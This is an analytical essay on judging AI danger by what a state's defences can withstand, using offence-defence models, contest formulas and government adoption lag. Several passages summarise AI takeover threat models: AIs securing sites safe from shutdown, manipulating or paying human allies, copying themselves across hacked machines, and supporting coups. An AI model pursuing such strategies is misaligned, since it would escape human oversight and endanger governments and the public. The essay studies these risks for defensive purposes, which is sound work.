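# Defining dangerous AI by what a state can withstand, and how the line moves as governments adopt AI

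## What it means to measure dangerous AI against a state's defences

One way to judge whether an AI system is dangerous is to ask whether it, or people using it, could overpower the institutions that keep order in a state and defend it. By this measure, the same system can be dangerous to one state and not to another. For example, a few dozen people might use an AI model that is good at finding software flaws to attack two governments. The first government has engineers watching its networks at all hours, a backup payments system and detectives who can trace the group. It loses a day of services and makes arrests within a month. The second has one overworked technical office and no backups. Its soldiers and police go unpaid for six weeks, some stop turning up, and an armed faction that had been waiting for such a moment drives into the capital.

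On this view, a model's danger depends on the state's defences as well as the model's capability. The danger threshold is the level of AI capability above which an attacker could defeat a given defence. If the defence improves, the threshold rises, and a model that used to be above it may now be below it, even though the model hasn't changed. This is a relative threshold, because it moves with current defences. A fixed threshold stays at a stated capability, amount of harm or date of comparison, whatever defenders can do now. The relative test is whether A > T(D), where A is the model's capability, D is the state's defences, and T rises as D does. In the fixed test, T is a constant.

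The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, published a list of "tripwire" capabilities that is a clear example of a fixed definition. To get onto the list, a threat had to carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. One tripwire is a model's ability to coach an untrained person through making and using a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic power. An advantage of this approach is that testers can look for that ability in a laboratory before anyone releases the model, without access to a government's secrets. But the cost of an outbreak depends on a state's defences, including its hospitals, its vaccine factories and how quickly its health ministry acts. Anyone who sets a dollar threshold therefore has to assume some level of defence, and that assumption goes out of date.

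A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. In the relative definition, the attacker can be either people using an AI system or a misaligned AI acting on its own. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, similarly divides experts' worries into humans weaponising AI and humans losing control of it.

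Researchers who study resilience have already come close to the relative definition. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) use "adaptation" to mean reducing the expected harm from advanced AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. That amounts to raising T while A stays fixed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its model is safe, distinguishes two ways a society's precautions can help, by making an attack less likely to succeed or by making a successful one less harmful. It suggests a developer might even argue that a model strengthens society so much that it is safe on net despite some misuse. That would be a bold argument today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, describes current efforts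 at resilience as "uneven and largely untested", so nobody knows T very precisely. These works also cover harm to society in general, which is a much wider subject than the survival of a government.

### Four outcomes

A government can survive an event that kills a great many of its people, and it can fall without a single death. "Overpower" could refer to any of these outcomes:

- An attacker harms many citizens. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The state was never at risk, and it later executed the sect's leaders.
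- An attacker disables one state function, such as tax collection or the emergency radio network, while the rest of the government carries on.
- An attacker displaces one government, either by taking its place or by leaving nobody in control of the country.
- An attacker defeats all states together, so that no government anywhere can resist.

An AI system could be past the danger threshold for one of these outcomes and well short of it for another, because the outcomes don't follow a single order of difficulty. An engineered pandemic might kill millions without bringing down any government, and a coup can remove a government without killing anyone.

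From here on, "overpowering a state" means displacing its government, and any other outcome is named separately. The term is limited in this way because a state that has lost citizens or the use of its tax office still has an organisation that can respond, rebuild and strengthen its defences, while a state that has lost its government may not.

### Defeating everyone combined

The highest of the four bars, defeating the combined forces of the whole world, has had much of the attention. In 2022 the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could one day do this. By defeat he meant that humans would end up "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He considered only whether AIs would win, not why they might attack. Earlier writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligence far better than any human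 at research, hacking and persuasion. Karnofsky thought that AIs of roughly human ability would suffice if there were enough of them.

Karnofsky's arithmetic relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He supposed that around 2036 somebody would train a system able to do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. He adapted his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts how much computation such a system would need. Training takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He treated 300 million as a starting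 point, because the copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply.

The result depends heavily on its inputs. If each copy cost ten times as much to run and training cost the same, there would be about 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US forces. A larger difficulty is that headcount doesn't measure military strength. Three hundred million remote workers cannot hold territory, and people can switch off the machines they run on. Karnofsky answers that the AIs would first secure a site safe from shutdown. They could win over human allies through manipulation, threats or genuine promises, and the allies would buy property and rent servers in their own names. From there the AIs could make money, develop their own weapons and hack into other people's. Karnofsky calls this part speculative, and it is the weaker half of the case. It relies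 on the AIs coordinating with one another, which he assumes at the outset. He adds that if they did, a balance of power between their owners would offer no protection.

The 300 million figure is an early illustration based on one imagined machine, with costs that Karnofsky chose to fit an arrival date of 2036, so it isn't an estimate for today. Axios reports that in February 2026 the 2026 safety report's experts judged that the systems available then could not cause humanity to lose control. For that to happen, AI would have to become much better at long-term autonomous planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown, among other things. Developers have released stronger models since that judgement.

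Defeating everyone is also an odd standard for any particular government to adopt, because that government would probably fall much sooner. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, each typically several hundred soldiers, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. So a few thousand people in the right place can displace a government, compared with the several hundred million AI workers Karnofsky describes. In such a case, the government depends for protection on everyone else's willingness to step in, which can't be measured by counting troops or computers.

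### A danger that depends on the police

Karnofsky compares AIs with all of humanity and says little about how any defender might prepare. Preparation is central to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom imagines a discovery that a nuclear bomb can be made with only a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. He argues that cities would then survive only if states could stop people from using the discovery. More generally, he hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited means of stopping crimes before they happen, there is no reliable way to settle the gravest problems between states, and human motives are so varied that a few people would destroy civilisation even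 if doing so greatly harmed them.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group that no punishment deters. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If each of them tried once to destroy a city, police who stopped 99 out of 100 attempts would still fail to stop more than 80.

The amount of policing needed depends on the technology. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, even with police of today's quality. But if the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one group has to succeed. He also writes of vulnerabilities "opening and closing". This is in effect a relative threshold, since a vulnerability opens when somebody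 discovers the dangerous method and closes when protection becomes affordable or the method stops being feasible.

Bostrom, however, is concerned with harm to citizens rather than the fall of a government. He sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. A government could fall long before harm reached that level. His remedy, a system of constant surveillance, also carries risks, and he concedes that such tools could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion. He warns that states might have to build the system before any specific threat appears, because construction would take years and the warning might be hours or days. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and saw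 dangers in relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom himself leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The relative definition doesn't depend on it, only on his more modest claim that the harm a technology does depends partly on who is in a position to stop it.

### What a state has to defend itself with

Policing is one part of state capacity, which is a state's ability to carry out its decisions by raising money, administering and enforcing. Defensive capacity is the part of state capacity used to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks on the state and its people.

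The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of what an attacker has to break in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). He defined a state as a group of people who successfully claim a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Because the claim must succeed, a government that cannot stop its rivals from using force has already partly ceased to be a state. Weber argued that to keep the monopoly, rulers need staff who obey them in return for pay and social standing, and control of the material resources used in administration. This suggests that there are easier ways to displace a government than beating its army. An attacker could stop the payroll, as in the example of the two governments, or forge so many orders that officers no longer know which to follow.

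Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, separated two things that people confuse when they call a state strong. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and put decisions into effect throughout the territory. Mann's example is a despot he calls the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and have her wish, provided that the person is at hand. Once her subjects are out of sight, she has trouble getting at them. Combining the two gives four types of state:

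| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: Assyria, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Infrastructural power is the relevant kind for defence. A government can be frightening and still be fragile. Mann notes that neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did, despite their rulers' freedom of action.

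Mann also warns against expecting states to keep a new technology to themselves. Writing began inside the state in Mesopotamia, where scribes used it to record property and debts, and it helped the first empires to rule. By about 1000 BC, simpler alphabets and parchment had spread it to traders, village priests and loose federations of small states, whose power came to rival that of the empires. Mann finds that virtually no technique of power necessarily belongs to the state. AI looks like another example, and it can spread much faster than writing did, since anyone can download an open-weight model on the day of its release. Whether that helps attackers more than defenders depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what the defender must spend to stop the attack.

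States differ widely in all this, and Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman measure the differences in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021). They divide state capacity into an extractive part (raising taxes), a coercive part (guarding borders, keeping order and enforcing the law) and an administrative part (making policy, delivering services and regulating business). They collected 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015, covering up to 163 countries in a given year. Nobody can observe capacity directly, so they treat it as a hidden quantity y and each indicator x as a noisy reading of it, x = c + λy + ε, where c and λ are constants for that indicator and ε is error. They estimate the y that best accounts for all the readings together. When they tried to recover two or three separate dimensions from the data, the models did not converge. The three parts rise and fall together, so a state that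 cannot collect income tax probably also has trouble controlling its territory.

The scores range from −2.31 to 2.96, with a standard deviation of 0.95. Somalia, Yemen and the Central African Republic were near the bottom in 2015. To show what one point means, Hanson and Sigman use an experiment in which economists posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and recorded how many came back and how quickly. About 60 per cent were returned, after 228 days on average. Among countries of similar income, one more point of capacity was associated with about 21 more letters returned in every hundred, and with a return some 69 days faster. Scores also change over time, even without AI. Between 1975 and 2015 they rose most in Uganda, Bolivia and Rwanda, and fell furthest in countries including Somalia, Libya and Venezuela.

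The number of police officers per head has almost no correlation with a state's overall capacity (0.03), and the number of soldiers per head has only a weak one (0.26), while the quality of the bureaucracy correlates at 0.81. Hanson and Sigman suggest that weak rulers may recruit more men because they are weak, or that organisation and technology may matter more than numbers. Either way, a government is unlikely to raise its danger threshold much by hiring more police or soldiers.

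These scores are a rough guide to how well a state would withstand an AI-assisted attack, but they stop in 2015 and measure government in general. For some attacks, a low-scoring state could even be safer, since a ministry that keeps its tax rolls on paper has no tax server to hack. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) is an attempt at a more suitable method, one that measures how vulnerable and how resilient a society is to advanced AI in particular.

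### One model, many thresholds

If defences differ this much, each state has its own danger threshold, and whether a model is dangerous depends on the state. A model released worldwide endangers at least one government if it exceeds the lowest threshold. A developer that tests such a model only against a rich country's defences can therefore miss the danger to states with weaker ones.

Models do reach the weakest states. *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), from the Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank, reviews a report by the AI company Anthropic on how people had misused its agent, Claude, for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns. The cases included Kenya, Mali, Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic, which is one of the three countries Hanson and Sigman name at the bottom of their scale.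 Hacking and propaganda fall far short of displacing a government, and some of the culprits were state propaganda institutions. Still, they used the same product that people use in Washington or Berlin. Anthropic can at least close the accounts it catches, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The rule of the lowest threshold should be based on uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's or group's ability to do something compared with doing it without that system. Some governments could already fall to rebels who have no AI. Without considering uplift, their threshold would be zero, and any AI system would count as dangerous. With uplift, a fragile state's threshold is the point at which AI makes an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed.

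Still, it is not obvious that the weakest state should decide what everyone else may use. Withholding a model has drawbacks, including for the fragile government, which might have used it to find weaknesses in its own systems. The answer depends largely on the outcome in question. A coup mostly hurts the country where it happens, but if a pathogen can kill billions from a single release, one state without safeguards endangers everyone. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

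Weak defenders can also get help from allies. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers' growing concern about their cybersecurity as AI models advance rapidly, and concludes from earlier cyber crises that these countries are stronger together. The D in T(D) should therefore include any outside help a government can count on. A small country whose allies will send engineers within hours has a higher threshold than its own ministries could give it, as long as that help remains available.

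## What happens when attacker and defender both get better AI

A government that adopts better AI raises its danger threshold, but the people who might attack it can usually get better AI too. The state ends up safer if its threshold, T(D), rises faster than the attacker's capability, A. Depending on the kind of attack, equal gains on both sides can leave the state exactly as safe as before, make it much safer, or put it in more danger for a while and less danger later.

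### The price of an attack

In the best-known account of the offence-defence balance, published in 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another country's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that Jervis had two measures in mind. One is how far spending on attack goes against spending on defence, and the other is how much a side gains by moving first. Most later writers look only at spending, but moving first may matter a good deal with AI. An attacker with a stock of zero-days (software flaws that have no fix because their makers do not yet know of them) has reason to use them before the defender's AI finds them.

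*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) gives the usual measure, which is the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $1 million and an attacker needs to spend $3 million to win, the balance is 3 to 1. The attacker's minimum cost is the danger threshold T(D) expressed in money, so dividing it by the defender's spending D gives a balance of T(D)/D.

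Sean Lynn-Jones, a security scholar at Harvard, had proposed a similar ratio in 1995, but he wrote as if it were the same at every scale. If an attacker always needed three times the defender's budget, $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million, and doubling both budgets would not change the outcome. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to what a particular defender has spent, so, as Garfinkel and Dafoe point out, it can change as budgets grow. Most of what follows depends on how it changes.

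*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings of the term, including the damage attacks do and the difficulty of carrying them out. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is less useful than pushing it towards defence. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) advised scholars to accept that there are several balances and stop looking for a single one. That advice applies to the danger threshold, because a country can be almost impossible to invade while its payments system is easy to disable.

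### Skill in using the technology

Some scholars doubt that technology determines the balance between attack and defence. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined four developments since 1850: railways, better artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology only occasionally favours one side, and that beliefs about which side it favours have little effect on whether countries go to war. Damon Coletta of the US Air Force Academy explains the reasoning in a review of Lieber's later book, *War and the Engineers*. Railways and tanks moved armies faster, which states could use for defence as well as attack. Better guns helped defenders less than expected because attacking troops learned to take cover. Coletta objects that Lieber separates equipment from the organisations that use it. The German army, for example, spent years reorganising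 and experimenting before its tanks broke through in France in 1940.

Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, centres his theory on organisation and tactics. In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Biddle (2001) reported that strategic and tactical choices explained the ease of attack better than technology did. In his book *Military Power* (2004), he argued that the way an army uses its forces matters as much as their number or the quality of their weapons. Biddle (2023) saw the same thing in Ukraine, observing in *Back In the Trenches* that both armies had adapted to each other's new weapons, so the weapons changed the results less than people expected. According to *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*, a notice from SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia University, he attributed the failure of Ukraine's offensive that summer to an orthodox Russian defence in depth,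 a kind that attackers have long found very hard to break through. The war has continued to change since he made these judgements in 2023.

If Biddle is right, two governments with the same AI model can have quite different thresholds if only one has practised using it. This fits Hanson and Sigman's finding that the quality of a bureaucracy tracks state capacity far better than the number of soldiers does. The comparison with tanks may not fully hold, though, because an AI agent, unlike a tank, comes with some skill of its own. That probably helps a badly organised gang more than a well-trained army, which already had most of the skill.

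### Two formulas for a contest

Economists model a fight with a contest function, a formula that calculates the attacker's chance of winning from each side's strength. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared two contest functions that give different chances when both sides grow stronger.

In the ratio form, the attacker's chance of winning is p = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Dᵐ), where A and D are the strengths of the attacker and defender, and m sets how much a lead counts. If m = 1 and the attacker has strength 1 and the defender 4, the attacker wins 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent, of the time. If both double their strength, the chance is 2/(2 + 8), still 20 per cent. Multiplying both strengths by the same number leaves the chance unchanged for any value of m, because the common factor cancels out.

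In the difference form, the attacker's chance of success depends only on the gap between the two sides: p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(D − A))), where e is about 2.718 and k sets how much each point of the gap counts. With k = 0.5, the same attacker starts with a chance of about 18 per cent. Doubling both A and D widens the gap from 3 to 6, and the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

| Attacker against defender | Ratio form (m = 1) | Difference form (k = 0.5) |
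|---|---|---|
| 1 against 4 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 against 8 (both double) | 20% | 5% |
| 5 against 8 (both gain 4) | 38% | 18% |
| 4 against 1 | 80% | 82% |
| 8 against 2 (both double) | 80% | 95% |

The third row shows that "equal gains" is ambiguous. Doubling both sides' strength helps the defender or changes nothing, but adding the same amount to each helps the attacker or changes nothing. To see which is closer to what AI does, suppose five hackers face a government agency with a thousand security engineers, and a new model does the work of a hundred skilled people for whoever runs it. The hackers now have the strength of 105 people and the agency has the strength of 1,100. In the ratio form, the hackers' chance of success rises from 0.5 per cent to nearly 9 per cent. If the agency has enough computers to run a thousand copies of the model, it can restore its lead. So a government's advantage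 may depend both on having the best model and on how many copies it can run and put to good use.

The last two rows are bad for weak states. In the difference form, doubling both sides' strength helps whichever side was already ahead, so the same general progress that makes a strong government safer can topple one that was already losing to its rebels.

Both formulas are only illustrations, since real attackers don't have a numerical strength such as 1 or 4. Looking at how a particular attack works helps us choose between the formulas or find a better one.

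### Attack first, defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe build their formulas this way, from the mechanics of each attack. They observe that technology can create a new kind of conflict, change how an existing kind works, or let both sides do more of what they already do. Scholars have studied the third effect least, but it matters especially for AI because running another copy of a program costs little.

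The simplest case is searching for zero-days. Suppose a government's software contains N flaws. Attacker and defender search independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender puts in D, the expected number of usable flaws is A × (N − D)/N, as long as neither side has found them all.

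Suppose there are N = 10 flaws and both sides make the same effort to find them. With 2 units of effort each, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 with 5 units each, then falls to 1.6 with 8 and zero with 10. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Later the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so any the attacker finds are probably already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

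By the same formula, if an attacker needs one usable flaw, the danger threshold is T(D) = 10/(10 − D). A government that raises its effort from 1 unit to 5 lifts the threshold only from 1.1 to 2, while going from 8 to 9 lifts it from 5 to 10. Beyond 9, an attacker can't expect to find even one usable flaw, however much effort it makes. A government that stops at 5 has therefore made more than half the effort needed to reach 9 but gained only a small part of the benefit. It also won't know how far along it is, because nobody knows how many flaws are left.

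Land invasions follow the same pattern. In the model's main example, an attacker can strike at any of ten points on a border, can send at most one unit of troops to each point, and needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has two units, the defender puts 0.2 units at each point, the attacker sends one unit to each of two points, and a total of 1.2 units get through. If each side has five, the defender puts half a unit at each point. The attacker would then need more than one unit at a point to break through, which exceeds the limit, so nothing gets through.

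Garfinkel and Dafoe find signs of this in the Second World War. France's Maginot Line of forts did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany went around it. With twice the resources on both sides, France might have closed the gap. In Normandy in 1944, the Allies deceived the Germans into spreading their troops over many possible landing sites. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended all of those sites, but the Allies could hardly have landed many more men at once because the beaches were already so crowded.

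Four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point stops nearly every attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point where the defender's cover is thin.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

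Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 90 per cent of the time. On average, one missile gets through in an attack of 10, and ten get through in an attack of 100, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. Firing more interceptors per missile would help, but the ship can only fire so many before they get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover in one place and each destroy several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is plausible, but far from certain, that such drones would eventually succeed.

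Attacks on a government's staff look more like the missile case, because a ministry cannot make its officials immune to bribes, threats or forged orders the way it can fix a flaw in its software. Disease may be even harder to defend against. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The defender's lead in AI would then help little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it. The report adds that research meant for defence can also speed up attacks.

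Even for software, a good outcome requires the defender to find flaws faster than they appear and to install the fixes, which can take a large organisation a long time. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but programmers and the AI systems that now write code add them all the time. Two AI tools are more likely than two people to find the same flaws, and this overlap may help the defender, because a flaw that both sides have found is no longer a zero-day.

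The benefits also won't reach everyone at once. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that customers gain some protection when large technology firms invest in security, but many also run software of their own that nobody else will secure. A finance ministry's phones may be very safe while the tax system a contractor wrote twenty years ago is still on the dangerous early part of the curve.

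### A hundred chances at a breach

Attackers can also gain by making many attempts. Suppose an attacker tries to break into 100 government offices and has a 1 per cent chance of success against each. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one breach is about 63 per cent.

If both sides get better AI, the defenders might halve the chance that any one attempt succeeds, to 0.5 per cent, while the attackers use AI agents to make ten times as many attempts, or 1,000. The chance of at least one breach would then be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, which is over 99 per cent. To hold it at 63 per cent, the defenders would have had to cut the success rate tenfold. Real improvements in defence can therefore be too small if the number of attempts grows faster than the success rate falls.

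Breaching one office, however, is not enough to overpower a state. If the attacker spreads those 1,000 attempts evenly over the 100 offices, each office has about a 5 per cent chance of being breached, so on average five are breached. If the attacker had to disable 20 offices to paralyse the government, the chance of success would be less than one in ten million. The government could keep working with the remaining offices, and would know that someone was attacking it.

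That calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which can be badly wrong. If all 100 offices use the same software, one flaw may let an attacker into all of them. The chance of a breach on a given day might then be lower than if the attempts were independent, but the breach would be a national emergency. For a state's survival, a small chance of losing all the offices at once is worse than a large chance of losing one, so governments have good reason to run some critical systems on different software.

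An attacker who wants to displace a government must also do more than break into a network. The attacker might need to enter the network, stay hidden, reach the systems that matter, disable them for weeks and have armed people ready to exploit the confusion. If each of these five steps has a 30 per cent chance of working, the whole plot has about a 0.2 per cent chance. The saying that an attacker has to succeed only once is true of the break-in, but after that the defender can defeat the plot by stopping any one of the remaining steps.

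AI could make the most difference by improving every step of the plot. If it doubled the chance of success at each of the five steps to 60 per cent, the plot's overall chance would rise from 0.2 per cent to nearly 8 per cent, about 32 times as high. A model that only finds software flaws improves one or two steps. A system that also plans, persuades, raises money and recruits could improve all five, and would be much more dangerous to a government even if it were no better at hacking. Some attacks, such as releasing a deadly pathogen, don't need so many steps, but they may not displace a government.

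### Has the balance ever moved much?

One reason to expect AI to change the balance between attackers and defenders little is that earlier technologies seem to have changed it little. Between 1400 and 2013, armies went from swords to guided missiles, yet the share of people who died in war each year shows almost no long-run trend. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. One possible explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to keep other hackers out, so a tool that helps only with attack may not change the two sides' relative power much.

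Deaths are a poor measure of how easy it is to attack. Defence was very strong in the First World War, yet the war killed millions. Death rates probably depend more on how much suffering countries will accept before they stop fighting. Losses on the internet are also a poor measure, because people put valuable things online only when they think they can protect them. Banks, for example, moved online after encryption had improved enormously. In the 1940s, teams of brilliant people could break an enemy's codes, but by the 2010s anybody could download encryption that governments could not expect to break directly. That looks like a large shift towards defence, even though it doesn't show up as a fall in cybercrime.

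Research on war doesn't settle the question. James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) finds "decidedly mixed" evidence that the balance affects how often wars occur. Major powers have stayed at peace with one another since nuclear weapons appeared, and states that share a border fight far more often than distant ones. Both patterns support the idea, because nuclear weapons and distance help defenders. Blagden's *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021) defends the idea against sceptics and argues that the balance affects the likelihood and severity of wars through its effect on deterrence.

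Swings in the death rate from war matter more to a government's survival than the long-run trend. The yearly rate has moved between roughly 1 and 100 per 100,000 people, and a government that collapses in a bad decade isn't restored when the rate returns to its average. The argument that attackers must also defend themselves applies best to rival states. Half a dozen attackers in a rented flat have little to protect, and a misaligned AI that has copied itself onto thousands of other people's computers can lose most of those copies and keep running. The long record is a good reason to doubt that AI will favour attackers permanently, but it is much weaker evidence that no government will be badly exposed for a few years.

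### Attackers who ignore the law

Two sides with the same AI may not be equally free to use it. Suppose a security company's defensive AI finds a hostile AI agent running on rented servers abroad. The defensive AI might be able to break in and shut the agent down, but the company would usually need the server owner's permission. Without it, perhaps only the police could act, and only if the agent had broken a law that applied there. The agent can steal money, pay people to help it and copy itself to any machine it can hack. If it instead broke no law until its final move, the police might have no grounds to stop it earlier.

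Delay alone can be harmful. Two days is quick for a court order, but if an agent doubled its number of copies every six hours, one copy would become 256 in that time.

Attackers often need less cooperation as well. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that AI can serve attack or defence, but that exploiting a weakness usually takes less coordination than protecting everything. A defender has to connect many systems and persuade many organisations to act together. They also note that the same AI system can favour attackers in one area and defenders in another, so attackers do not always have the advantage.

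The law gives defenders advantages too. A government can raise money openly, hire thousands of people, order a telephone company to hand over records and warn the public on television, while a hostile group has to work in secret. A government can also change the law, which a bank or a hospital cannot, so legal limits probably weaken private defenders more than they weaken the state. Governments are more constrained abroad, where they need the other country's consent to act against a server.

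Removing the limits altogether would be risky. An official with the power to enter any computer in the country can misuse it. A government that ignores its own laws may also lose the obedience of its staff, and Weber argued that its power depends on them. A government can still decide in advance who may act against a hostile AI, on whose machines and under what supervision, so that it doesn't spend the first hours of an attack working out who has the authority to respond.

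## How delays in government adoption move the threshold

A government gains nothing from a better AI model until its staff can use it. The adoption lag is the time between a capability first existing and an organisation using it effectively. Attackers have a lag too, but it is often shorter, so a government can fall behind them even while it is adopting AI.

A simple calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose an attacker uses AI that is *a* months old and the state uses AI that is *d* months old, counting from when the capability first existed anywhere, including inside a developer's offices. The state's other advantages, such as its staff, computers, legal powers and control of its own networks, multiply its strength by *K*. The defence fails when the attacker's AI is more than *K* times as capable as the state's, so the danger threshold is *K* times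 the capability of the AI the state actually uses.

If the capability of the newest models doubles every h months, the attacker's AI is 2^((d − a)/h) times as capable as the state's. This ratio is the attacker's edge, and the defence fails when it is greater than K.

Suppose a state can withstand an attacker whose AI is up to 10 times as capable as its own (K = 10), and the state's AI is 18 months old (d = 18). An attacker whose AI is six months old is then 12 months ahead. If capability doubles every six months, that lead is two doublings, so the attacker's AI is 4 times as capable and the state's defence holds. It would also hold against an attacker with the newest model, which would be 8 times as capable. But if capability doubles every three months, the 12-month lead is four doublings, so the attacker's AI is 16 times as capable and the defence fails.

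| Capability doubles every | Age of attacker's AI | Attacker's edge | Result with K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 4 | State holds |
| 6 months | 0 months | 8 | State holds |
| 3 months | 6 months | 16 | Defence fails |
| 3 months | 0 months | 64 | Defence fails |

The first and third rows have the same lags and differ only in the pace of progress. A government that tracks its lag in months could therefore see no change while its position got much worse. The number of doublings it is behind would be a better guide.

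### What the state's other advantages are worth

Rearranging the formula gives the longest delay a state can afford. It holds as long as it is less than h × log₂K months behind the attacker:

| K | Affordable delay if capability doubles every 6 months | Affordable delay if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 10 months |
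| 100 | 40 months | 20 months |

Each doubling of K lets a government lag by one more doubling time. To raise K from 10 to 100, it would need ten times the advantage in everything except the age of its AI. It could then lag another 20 months, or only ten if progress were fast. Updating its software sooner would usually be cheaper than gaining that advantage.

The result depends on K, which nobody has measured. With K = 5, the attacker with the newest model wins even at the slower pace. With K = 20, the state survives the scenario in the third row of the first table. K also varies with the kind of attack. It might be large for a raid on a well-guarded data centre and less than 1 for an engineered disease, where the defender may need better tools than the attacker to withstand the attack.

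K also changes. In the earlier example of five hackers facing a thousand security engineers, the new model cut the state's advantage in numbers from 200:1 to about 10:1, although neither side had fallen behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a rough measure of the pace of AI progress. It uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, in hours of work for a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 5.5 months for closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. A doubling time of six months is therefore close to the recent pace, and three months is faster than either measurement.

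A model that can do a 12-hour job is not necessarily twice as useful to a group of plotters as one that can do a six-hour job, though. The leading models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024 on a general capability index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The same progress can look like equal yearly gains on one scale and repeated doubling on another, and it isn't clear which scale better reflects the power to overwhelm a government.

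### Lags that shrink, grow or jump

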